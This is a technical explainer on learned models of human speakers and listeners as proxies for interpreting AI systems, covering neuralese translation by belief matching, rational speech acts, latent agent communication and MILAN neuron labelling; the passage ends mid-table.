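# Learned models of human speakers and listeners as the standard for interpreting AI systems

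## Models of how people speak and listen, and why interpretation needs them

Researchers who study AI systems often have to describe in ordinary language things such as a message between two programs, the activity of an artificial neuron, or the grounds for a decision. How good the description is depends on what people take its words to mean. Asking people is slow and costs money, so many methods use a trained model instead. Such a model is a human proxy, meaning that it describes, interprets or judges something in place of people. The idea grew out of cognitive science, where researchers had developed mathematical models of how people choose and understand words. Neural networks trained on human descriptions came next, and today the proxy is often a general-purpose language model.

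In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained neural networks to drive two simulated cars that had to cross the same junction without seeing each other. At every step, each car could send the other a vector, a list of 64 numbers. Nobody specified what the numbers should mean. They might encode the car's exact coordinates, or they might only mark when it enters and leaves the junction. A researcher who wants to write down in English what a vector means can't ask a translator, because nobody speaks both languages.

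The same difficulty arises inside a single system. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with those before producing words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can check an English explanation of an activation directly, because nobody knows beforehand what the activation encodes. The problem has become more pressing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves human overseers less to read.

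Suppose the researcher writes "near the junction" beside one of the car's vectors. This description is in effect a prediction that people who read it will come to believe roughly what the vector is evidence for. It can't be correct the way a copied number is, because the vector contains no English. If readers take the phrase to mean ten metres away, and the car sends that vector when it is forty metres away, the description misleads them even if it sounds sensible.

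### From a speaker to a listener

Predicting how readers will respond requires a model of them. A speaker model gives the probability that a person would produce each possible message in a given situation, written p(message | state). The state is whatever the message is about, such as the position of a car. A listener model gives a person's belief after receiving the message, which is a probability distribution over states, written p(state | message).

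Records of human behaviour often supply only the speaker's half. Andreas and colleagues, for instance, recorded close to 400 driving games between pairs of crowd workers, with more than 2,000 messages, and fitted a small network that predicts a person's message from what that person can see. Bayes' rule turns a speaker model of this sort into a listener model:

p(state | message) = p(message | state) × p(state) / sum over all states s of [p(message | s) × p(s)]

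Here p(state) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone has spoken.

A reference game illustrates the rule. A speaker describes one of several items, and a listener must pick it out. In this example, the items are three colour patches (cobalt, teal and emerald), all equally likely to be the target, and the speaker can say only "blue" or "green". The speaker's probabilities below are invented, and the listener's beliefs are calculated from them.

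| Patch | Speaker says "blue" | Speaker says "green" | Belief after "blue" | Belief after "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Teal | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Emerald | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The equal priors cancel, so the belief after "blue" is each entry in the "blue" column divided by the column's total. For cobalt, this is 0.90 / 1.25 = 0.72. Unequal priors change the result. If teal is the target in half of all rounds and each of the other patches in a quarter, the same word from the same speaker gives cobalt a probability of 0.58 and teal 0.39.

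All this assumes a listener who knows how speakers talk and uses that knowledge to compute a probability distribution. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that people do not in general compute such a distribution explicitly, but rely on earlier findings that people often behave as if they did.

### Measuring the gap between two beliefs

If an AI agent plays the colour game, its logs might show that it sends one vector in 50% of the rounds with a cobalt target, 45% of those with teal and 5% of those with emerald. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees this vector should believe that the target is cobalt with probability 0.50, teal with 0.45 and emerald with 0.05. Neither English word produces exactly that belief in a listener, so a researcher who has to choose one needs a measure of how far off each would be.

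Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences across states. Between the vector's belief and the belief after "blue", the distance is (0.22 + 0.21 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.22. For "green", it is 0.49. If an action has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the colour, a person who relies on "blue" will misjudge its average value by at most 0.22.

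Kullback–Leibler divergence treats one distribution, P, as the truth and the other, Q, as an approximation to it. For each state it takes the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, and it then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all states s of P(s) × log[P(s) / Q(s)]

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes Kullback–Leibler divergence as essentially the expected number of extra bits needed to encode signals from P with a code designed for Q. With the vector's belief as the truth (P) and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.11 for the belief after "blue" and 1.02 for the belief after "green". Identical beliefs would give zero. The order matters, since taking the belief after "green" as the truth instead gives 1.12.

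Overconfidence affects the two measures very differently. Suppose a listener model rules out emerald on hearing "blue" and so believes 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Its total variation distance from the vector's belief is 0.25, hardly worse than before, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to something that does happen. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence (in the earlier example, the limit is 0.24 and the actual distance is 0.22). A small divergence therefore ensures a small distance, but not the reverse. Andreas and colleagues translate agents' messages by looking for the smallest divergence between the beliefs the messages produce. They use total variation distance only to prove that the players lose at most a limited amount of reward with such a translation.

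### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

The speaker's probabilities in the colour table were given without justification. Cognitive scientists have tried to derive such probabilities from the assumption that speakers want to be understood. The best-known attempt is the rational speech acts framework, which goes back to *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012).

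Scontras and colleagues work through a small case with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. It starts from a literal listener, who on hearing "blue" splits the probability evenly between the two blue objects and on hearing "circle" is certain. A speaker then chooses words by their effect on that listener:

p(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [log p_literal(object | word) − cost of the word])

The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word. With α = 1 and no costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three, while a speaker who means the blue square is equally likely to say "blue" or "square". A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. On hearing "blue", the listener infers the square with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

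Frank and Goodman tested their model by asking people online to bet on either the word a speaker would use or the object a speaker meant. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues re-examined the original items in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021) and found that reasoning about the speaker would single out an answer in only about 17% of them. In roughly a third, the word already picked out one object, and in about 40%, no amount of reasoning could determine the answer. In three new experiments, a literal listener model that used only word meanings and priors fitted people's choices as well as the full model did.

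Sikos and colleagues conclude that people in the speaker's role in these games were informative, but people in the listener's role rarely took that into account. This matters for the colour table because an accurate speaker model, correctly inverted, can still yield a wrong model of listeners. The games were single rounds played over the web, with little to encourage careful thought, and people may well reason more in real conversation. Even so, a correlation of 0.99 was compatible with listeners mostly not doing what the model described.

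### Learning the models from human descriptions

The early models needed a hand-written list of words and meanings, which limited them to toy worlds. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) replaced the list with two neural networks trained on captions that people had written for about 10,000 cartoon scenes. One network, the literal speaker, learned to caption a scene, and the other, the literal listener, learned to pick which of two scenes a caption described. To distinguish a target scene from a similar one, the program drew 100 captions from the speaker, scored each mainly by how likely the listener was to choose the target, and kept the best. For example, if the target shows an owl wearing a hat in a tree and the other scene lacks only the tree, "the owl is wearing a hat" is true of both scenes and doesn't help the listener choose.

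Andreas and Klein then tested the captions on people. With captions chosen using the model listener, people picked the correct picture 81% of the time, against 64% with captions from the literal speaker alone and 69% with an earlier method. On pairs of scenes that differed in a single object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%. The model listener had picked captions that helped human listeners, which is the kind of evidence needed to use it as a proxy for them. Andreas and Klein also recognized that a search for whatever the listener network scores highly could find sentences that get the right response from the network but no longer resemble anything a person would say. To prevent this, they included the literal speaker in the score with a small weight of 0.02, which restored nearly perfect fluency with little loss of accuracy.

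In *Colors in Context* (2017), Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues modelled speakers and listeners using 53,365 messages from pairs of people playing a reference game with three colour patches. They trained one listener network directly and derived another listener from their speaker network by Bayes' rule. If both networks had been perfect models of the same people, and people were Bayesian, the two listeners would have agreed. The derived listener was less accurate, at 80.5% on development data against 83.3% for the direct one, but a blend of the two beat either one because they failed on different items. The speaker network took in all three patches, whereas the direct listener had to guess a region of colour from the words alone, and on "drab green not the bluer one" it chose the wrong green. The final blend, which also included a rational-speech-acts listener, reached 87% on the test set,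 compared with 91% for human listeners.

### Where a proxy comes from

Both projects trained their proxies on human data. This bases the proxy on actual people, but each new subject requires new data. Monroe and colleagues, for example, recruited 967 crowd workers to cover only patches of colour. There are now two cheaper alternatives. One is to prompt a general language model to act as the speaker or listener, and the other is to train the proxy jointly with the system it has to interpret.

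*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compared prompted models with 708 people in a party game. A speaker gives a clue to a hidden number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and a listener guesses the number. When the clue was "early winter" and the number was 70, people guessed 76 on average. The best model in each family tracked people's average guesses closely, with correlations typically above 0.9. But the models put most of their probability on a few values, while people's guesses were more spread out. Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes this kind of overconfidence.

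In the same experiment, using a model as the listener gave the wrong result about whose clues were better. Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, wrote clues with the help of a rational-speech-acts step. When Qwen3 also did the guessing, its own clues led to an average error of 6.79 points and human clues to 9.85, so Qwen3 seemed to be the better speaker. When people guessed, the average error was 11.61 for Qwen3's clues and 8.98 for human clues. With a different model, Llama 3 70B, as the listener, the errors were about the same for both sets. Part of Qwen3's lead therefore probably came from an advantage in reading its own clues, which a high correlation with human guesses had not revealed.

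Joint training uses no human readers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into English and another to rebuild the activation from that English alone. The second copy is a co-trained listener, meaning that it learns together with the speaker it has to understand. It recovers 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. To keep the text in recognisable English, they first train on ordinary summaries and then apply a Kullback–Leibler penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstruction score compares vectors rather than claims,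 so a good score does not establish that the English is true. Anthropic itself shows an explanation that places the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that did not contain it.

### What a proxy does

A speaker model is a proxy that describes a colour, a scene or a neuron as a person would. A listener model is a proxy that interprets a message and returns a belief, or a choice based on one. A judge is a proxy that returns a verdict, such as which of two answers is better. Researchers call a language model that replaces human annotators in assessing the quality or correctness of text a language-model judge. Judging differs from interpreting. A judge should accept "the owl is wearing a hat" as a correct description of a picture that shows this, but the same description doesn't help a listener choose between two owls in hats.

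Models that are good at judging language are not reliably good at producing it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, gave 14 language models matched tasks in judging whether language was appropriate (which they call listening) and in producing appropriate language. Many of the models were considerably better judges than speakers. The gap was especially wide for questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?", which they tested on three of the models. Two small ones, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B, seldom rejected the assumption in their own answers, yet were moderately good at recognising whether a given answer had rejected it. Models that judged an item correctly also did not reliably answer that item correctly. A researcher who has checked a model against human judges therefore still has to check it against human speakers before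 using it to write descriptions.

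## Translating messages between AI agents by comparing the beliefs they produce

Andreas and colleagues wanted a dictionary between the vectors their agents exchanged, which they call neuralese, and short English phrases. Machine translation normally learns from parallel text, such as the same speech in French and English, but nobody has parallel text for neuralese. One substitute is to find the phrase z' that people use most often in the situations where an agent sends a given vector z, which means choosing the z' with the highest p(z' | z). They call this direct translation and use it as a baseline.

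Direct translation goes wrong when people and agents respond differently to the same situation. Andreas and colleagues give an example in slides about the work. Suppose people mostly say "not sure" to a hard question, while a machine that can work out the answer sends its vector for "yes". Because the two messages often occur in response to the same question, direct translation renders the machine's "yes" as "not sure".

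In the colour game from the previous section, the agent's vector justified a belief of 0.50 in cobalt, 0.45 in teal and 0.05 in emerald. Suppose that people now say "not sure" in 60% of rounds, whatever the colour, and otherwise choose between "blue" and "green" as before. In the rounds where the agent sends its vector, a person would say "not sure" with probability 0.60, "blue" with 0.235 and "green" with 0.165. Direct translation therefore gives "not sure", which gives a listener no information and leaves each colour at one third. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the vector's belief to that uniform belief is 0.24, against 0.11 for the belief produced by "blue", so comparing beliefs gives "blue". People now say "blue" less often, but this doesn't change the belief it produces, because the reduction is the same for every colour and cancels in Bayes' rule.

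### Scoring a candidate translation

The two players usually see different things. If x_a is what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes, the listener's belief after message z is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) × p(x_a, x_b) / sum over all x_a' of [p(z | x_a') × p(x_a', x_b)]

This is Bayes' rule as before, with the listener's own view added. The view matters because two messages can agree in one context and differ in another. A listener choosing between navy and yellow will pick navy on hearing either "dark" or "blue". If the choice is between navy and sky blue, "dark" still settles it and "blue" doesn't. Andreas and colleagues therefore average the divergence over contexts:

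q(z, z') = sum over all x_a, x_b of p(x_a, x_b | z, z') × KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z', x_b))

The weight p(x_a, x_b | z, z') is proportional to p(x_a, x_b) × p(z | x_a) × p(z' | x_a). A situation gets the most weight when it is common, the agent would send the vector in it, and a person might well say the phrase. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest q, and the translation of a phrase is the vector with the lowest q.

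Both the sum in q and the sum inside the divergence run over every possible observation, which is far too many to compute. Andreas and colleagues approximate them by sampling:

1. Draw a situation (x_a, x_b) from the game.
2. Keep the listener's view x_b fixed and draw several other things the speaker might have been seeing. These are the distractors.
3. For the true x_a and each distractor, calculate how likely the agent is to send the vector and how likely a person is to say the phrase.
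4. Rescale each set of likelihoods so that it sums to one. This gives two beliefs over the same short list of possibilities, and the divergence between them is easy to compute.
5. Repeat for many situations and take the weighted average.

The program does this for every phrase in a fixed list and keeps the best one. It needs the frequency of each situation, which is easy to get in a game the researchers wrote themselves.

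### Where the model of human speakers enters

In step 3, a trained network gives the probability that a person would say the phrase. The procedure represents people only through this probability, which it uses both to compute the belief that the phrase produces and to weight each situation.

The network has a single hidden layer of 128 units and outputs a probability for each item in the inventory. Andreas and colleagues explain in an appendix that the inventory for colours was every word that occurred at least five times in the data. For birds it was the 50 most frequent two-word sequences, and for driving it was every message that players had sent more than three times. The method can't compose a new phrase for a vector that none of these items fits. It returns the item with the lowest q, even when all of them are poor translations.

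The agent's side of the comparison is also a model. An agent's message depends on both its current observation and its memory of earlier steps, so Andreas and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the agent's messages from the current observation alone. They also added random noise to the channel between the agents, partly to smooth the probabilities of the message vectors. But researchers can run an agent as often as they like to check the imitation, while getting more evidence about the human side means recruiting more people.

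### Preserving beliefs or preserving actions

One could instead define a good translation as one that makes the listener act correctly. Andreas and colleagues use a small example to show that this differs from matching beliefs. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, including "hexagon". The other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the target's size. "Many" covers the hexagon, which is large, and a small shape, so the listener can't tell from it which lever to pull. "Few" covers only another large shape, so translating "hexagon" as "few" leads the listener to pull the correct lever but believe the target is the wrong shape.

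If the aim is to preserve beliefs, the translation of "hexagon" is "many". The listener then gives the hexagon a probability of one half, which is as close to the truth as this language allows, but has no reason to prefer either lever. If the aim is to preserve actions, the translation is "few". The listener will then pull the right lever, but will be certain that the target is a different shape.

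Andreas and colleagues chose to compare beliefs because they wanted people to understand what a system represents as well as to work with it. This seems the right choice for anyone inspecting an AI system, since a translator that optimizes for actions will mistranslate whenever a false translation leads to a better result. However, a belief-preserving translation can reduce the players' reward, and the first of the paper's two propositions is an attempt to limit that loss.

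### The two propositions

Proposition 1 concerns a simplified game with one message and one action. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what the two players observe and on the action. The listener is rational, meaning it chooses the action with the highest average reward under its belief. If q(z, z') is at most D, a listener who receives the translation earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original.

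The proof has three steps. First, by Pinsker's inequality, with Jensen's inequality to handle the averaging over contexts, the average total variation distance δ between the two beliefs is at most √(D/2). Second, if two beliefs are δ apart, the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs by at most δ between them. The third step uses this bound twice. The action that is best under the original belief has an expected reward at most δ lower under the translated belief. The listener picks the best action under the translated belief, which does at least as well under that belief, and this action's expected reward is at most δ lower under the original belief. The listener's expected reward under the original belief is therefore at most 2δ below the best possible, and 2δ is at most √(2D).

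The limit is loose. For "blue" in the colour game, D is 0.11, which guarantees only that the loss is no more than 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, q has to be below 0.005. Once D reaches 0.5, the proposition no longer limits the loss, so it guarantees nothing about translating "hexagon" as "many", where D is 0.69.

The proof also has a gap, because D is an average over situations in which both messages are likely, while the reward is an average over all the situations in which the agent sends its vector. For example, suppose two road layouts are equally common and a vector always means a left turn. On the first layout, people say "bridge" for a left turn and for nothing else. On the second, they almost never say "bridge", and when they do, they nearly always mean a right turn. The second layout therefore gets almost no weight in D, and q is close to zero. But a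 listener who hears "bridge" on the second layout will expect a right turn, so the translation fails in half of the games. The limit holds if the listener's context never changes. Andreas and colleagues present both propositions as results about idealized games, meant to give intuition. The proof also assumes that the listener holds exactly the belief that the human speaker model implies, so the guarantee extends to real readers only as far as that model is right.

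Proposition 2 is about people who play in different ways. Some drivers might report their position on the map and others their position relative to a landmark, and the agent may do only one of these. Suppose that the groups share no messages and that only one group's messages produce exactly the same beliefs as the agent's. Then every vector translates into a message from that group, even if few people belong to it, whereas direct translation would favour the larger group.

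This follows from the definition, since a q of zero is better than any positive q. In practice, the speaker model also has few examples of a rare strategy to learn from. In the driving game, the inventory excluded messages that players sent three times or fewer, so the method could not have found them.

### Results in three games

In the two reference games, both players saw a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the listener had to pick the target. The human data for these games came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions, which people had not produced while playing. For the driving game, pairs of crowd workers played together. Andreas and colleagues told them that they were driving in thick fog and could talk to the other car but not see it. Messages had to be one to three words long. The workers played 382 games on five road layouts, each an eight-by-eight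 grid, and 100 of the games served as the test set.

In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two possible states and had to guess which one the speaker had been in, so random guessing would score 0.50. When the message was in English, the listener was a model that Andreas and colleagues call a "model human". The table gives the share of correct guesses for belief matching, direct translation, and a phrase or vector picked at random. The last column gives the same listener's score with untranslated messages in its own language.

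| Game | Speaker and listener | Random | Direct | Belief matching | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
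| Driving | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching comes first in every row. For colours and birds, the model listener does about as well with translated vectors as with phrases from people. The best-scoring words for one colour vector were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple", and for another they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". The inventory had only single words, so "hot" is presumably half of "hot pink".

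On colours, the translated vectors did slightly better than the human words, at 0.86 against 0.83. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had found a more effective strategy than the people in the data. The gap could also come from the difference in task, since the agent had learned to tell two colours apart, while the people had only named colours.

Driving is much harder. The score of 0.57 is about a quarter of the way from chance to the 0.77 that the model listener reaches with human messages. Direct translation scores 0.45, worse than picking phrases at random. Andreas and colleagues give no error bars, and with 100 test games a seven-point lead over chance is modest evidence. The driving game is also the one most like the problem that motivated the work, because the messages could be about many different things and the researchers did not know beforehand which.

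A second test measured behaviour in the driving task. The program replayed a recorded human player's moves and messages, translated the messages into vectors and let an agent drive the other car. The agent earned an average reward of 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random vectors. Two agents using their own language earned 1.93. The completion rate was 0.67 for both belief matching and direct translation. The replayed human couldn't react to anything the agent sent, so this tested only the translation from English into neuralese. It doesn't show whether a person could drive safely by relying on a translated vector.

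### The model listener and its agreement with people

The model listener in these tests is separate from the speaker network that the translator uses. It is a simple regression model that scores how well a phrase fits a state. It represents the phrase as a bag of words, which records the words but not their order, so it treats "you before me" and "me before you" as the same message. Andreas and colleagues fitted the model to the human training data and report that it matched people's judgments 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving. On that basis, they considered it a reasonably accurate proxy for human interpretation.

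Andreas and colleagues do not say which messages they used to measure this agreement. The same three figures appear in the results as the model listener's accuracy on untranslated human phrases, and their slides label the colour figure "English → English*", where the asterisk marks the model. They therefore most likely measured agreement on phrases written by people and treated the speaker's choice of phrase for a known target as the human judgment, with no human listener involved. If so, the agreement rates do not cover translated vectors, which are the messages the listener had to interpret in the experiment.

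### Structure inside the messages

Because a dictionary treats each vector as a unit, it can't show whether the vectors have parts that combine, as words do. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, looked for such parts in a different game. The speaker sees up to 20 objects, some of which are targets, and the listener has to mark the targets. People had already written 4,170 descriptions for 273 instances of the game. Each came with a logical formula, which gave a phrase like "all green objects that are not a triangle" an exact meaning that a computer could evaluate. These formulas took the place of a learned model of human speakers.

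Andreas and Klein compared a vector with a description by applying both to many other scenes. They ran the trained listener network with the vector on each scene and evaluated the description's formula on the same scene. They needed other scenes because any correct message picks out the same objects in the original scene, whatever it means. For example, a vector for "the red ones" and one for "the circles" would pick out the same objects in a scene where all the circles are red and nothing else is.

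The formula that people most often used in a scene predicted the network's decision about a single object 92% of the time and about a whole scene 63% of the time. For 35% of the vectors, it matched the network's decisions in every scene tried. For a simpler theory, that the listener marks only objects identical to one of the original targets, the figures were 74%, 27% and 5%. So the network often generalized as a person's description would, though usually not in every scene.

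Andreas and Klein then collected pairs of vectors whose matching descriptions negated each other, and fitted one matrix to turn the first of each pair into the second. When they applied the matrix to new vectors, the listener network's interpretation of the results matched the negated formula on 97% of objects, and matched it in every scene for 45% of the vectors. The approach worked less well for "or" (92% and 19%) and "and" (90% and 37%). For "and", the simple theory already got 81% of objects right. The negation result is better evidence about meaning than a dictionary entry, because it predicts how the listener network will treat a vector that no speaker has sent.

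The 2025 project *Neural Babel* used a similar game and tried to translate the vectors directly. Its data came from 72 rules, such as "red and circle" or "not red", applied to scenes of five objects. The speaker network sent a vector of 12 numbers, and the pair marked the right objects 99.56% of the time. Vectors for different rules had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, almost as high as the 0.91 for vectors for the same rule. Subtracting the average vector widened the gap, with similarities of −0.07 for different rules and 0.25 for the same rule.

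A program had generated the rules, so every vector came paired with its rule, the equivalent of the parallel text that the 2017 work lacked. A translator network learned to output the rule as three words from a 13-word vocabulary. It got the whole rule right 38% of the time, and 43% of the time its answer at least selected the right objects. Only 61% of its outputs were valid rules, and 71% of those selected the right objects. The network chose each of the three words independently, which probably caused some of the errors. But vectors for the same rule had low similarity even after the correction, and the project's write-up suggests that the vectors also carry other information, such as how many objects the speaker has to select. If so, even a translator with a perfect score would recover only the rule and miss the rest of what the vector conveys.

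### Translating without shared situations

Belief matching needs messages from people and agents about the same kind of situation, and a record of the situation behind each message. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate without linking messages to situations. They class the 2017 method as relying on parallel pairs, but it doesn't pair individual messages, although it does need both kinds of speaker modelled on the same states. In their experiment, agents described photographs to each other in messages of six symbols, and the listener picked the right photograph out of ten 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were. The translator then learned from separate collections of agent messages and English captions, using methods developed for translating between human languages without parallel text.

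The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions that runs from 0 to 100. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the system was extracting real information from the trained agents' messages. The same system scored only 5.65 when translating Chinese captions. Levy and colleagues also scored the translations with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. The best translations reached 0.19, compared with 0.15 for messages from untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions.

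The translations sometimes named several things in the photograph and then added something that wasn't there, such as "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of caption lengths in the training data. A translator that has learned what captions usually look like can produce a plausible one whether or not the message supports it, and a reader can't tell which parts came from the agent. Levy and colleagues propose that future work translate the English back into symbols and test whether the original listener still understands them, which would make the listener's response part of the definition of a good translation again.

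### Vectors and codes between language models

The vectors that agents exchange today often come from language models. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model passes another its final activations instead of words, and a small trained adapter fits them to the receiver. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the messages as opaque and says people need extra tools to interpret them. It reports that designers tend to keep ordinary language for whatever people need to oversee and use vectors for the steps in between.

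*Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post, discusses the 2017 paper as existing work towards better translators for language models. However, the method would be difficult to apply to them. A driver's state is a position, a direction, a goal and a map, so a program can list the possible states and assign each a probability. Nobody has such a list for a language model halfway through a mathematics problem, or a record of what people would say in each of its states. Work on these systems has mostly used other tools. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines vectors with text, examined which parts of a message the receiving model attends to and plotted the vectors to see whether they grouped by task. It acknowledges that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

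Belief matching also assumes that the receiving model uses the evidence in a message, which it may not do in these systems. The belief β(z, x_b) depends on when the sender produces the vector, so a translation gives what the vector is evidence for, not whether the receiver uses that evidence. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the sender's message with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, adding the vector channel raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by 15 percentage points. With messages about the wrong problem, 8.33 points of that gain remained, so even a perfect translation of the messages would have explained only the other 6.67 points.

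On easier arithmetic problems, the channel changed the score by only −1 point, the net result of two opposite effects. Having any message at all lowered the score by 6.17 points, and having the right one raised it by 5.17. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, both effects changed sign, although that test used only 60 problems.

Researchers have also used language models as interpreters. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents develop a compressed code for reporting faults and prescribing repairs, and another language model annotates their messages. The annotator is given a grammar of the code and the preceding conversation, and has to decide, for example, whether an agent is asking what a symbol means. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) automates the search for rules that connect messages to meanings, and tests this on a simple two-agent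 game. In *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions*, Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025) had GPT, Claude, Deepseek and Grok translate in the opposite direction, from human instructions into the symbols that a maze-running agent had formed for regions of its world. The models had some success, but it depended heavily on how finely the agent had divided the maze and how complex the task was.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested agents' messages on people. A GPT model described synthetic flags, and 15 participants tried to pick each flag out of ten. They were right 85% of the time with natural five-word descriptions, 43% when the sender had to be efficient and use a single word, and 31% with covert descriptions. Four models in the listener's place averaged 80%, 47% and 33%, close to the human figures. But when the listener was GPT, the same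 model family as the sender, it was more accurate than the people in all three conditions. Using GPT alone as a stand-in for human readers would therefore have overestimated how well people understand GPT's descriptions.

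## Labelling neurons with a model of how people describe images

The dictionaries for colours, birds and driving could only return phrases from a fixed list, and methods for labelling neurons in image networks long had the same limit. A neuron here is a unit that produces one number, its activation, for each image or patch of an image. An earlier method, Network Dissection, compared the regions that activated a neuron with regions that people had marked as "sky", "dog" and so on, and gave the neuron the label whose regions best matched its own. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which replaces the list with a speaker model that composes its own phrases.

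### From image regions to a description

MILAN first reduces the neuron to a set of examples, E. It finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the region of each where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. The later steps use only these marked images.

A trained captioning network gives p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the marked regions as d. A small language model, trained on the same descriptions without the images, gives p(d), the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron.

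MILAN compares the two by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely a description is for these regions than for neurons in general:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

By Bayes' rule, the PMI between a description d and the regions E equals log p(E | d) − log p(E). Since p(E) is the same for every description, the description with the highest PMI makes these regions most probable to a listener who uses the speaker model to infer regions from descriptions.

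On its own, PMI tends to produce broken English, because subtracting log p(d) penalizes common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore give the subtraction a weight of 0.2:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

They also restrict the candidates to phrases to which the captioning network gives a high probability. A beam search builds descriptions word by word, keeping the 50 most probable at each step, and the program rescores the final 50 with this formula.

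One neuron in the paper activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them using natural logarithms.

| Description | Probability for these regions | Probability for any neuron | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green areas" | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.20 | −1.60 |
| "grass" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 5.70 | −0.38 |
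| "animals grass near" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −4.14 |

An ordinary captioner would output "grass", unweighted PMI would select the garbled phrase, and weighted PMI selects "grass near animals". "Grass" is 40 times as common in general as "grass near animals", and 40 to the power 0.2 is about 2.1, so the specific phrase scores higher as long as people would use it for these regions at least about half as often as "grass".

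The weighted score can also be written as 0.8 × log p(d | E) + 0.2 × pmi(d; E), which makes it mostly a speaker with a small contribution from a listener. MILAN therefore depends much more on what people tend to say than Andreas and Klein's 2016 caption program did, which relied mostly on the listener and gave the speaker a weight of only 0.02.

### Agreement with human descriptions

MILAN needs descriptions of what several image regions have in common, but existing caption datasets describe single scenes. Hernandez and colleagues so built their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, from about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. For each neuron, three crowd workers described the marked images, which gave 60,000 descriptions. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned 8 cents for it.

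To test MILAN on an unfamiliar network, they trained it on the other networks and compared its labels with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are from a language model's word vectors. The table also gives the average agreement between annotators, measured the same way. ImageNet consists mainly of pictures of objects, and Places365 mainly of pictures of scenes.

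| Held-out network | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

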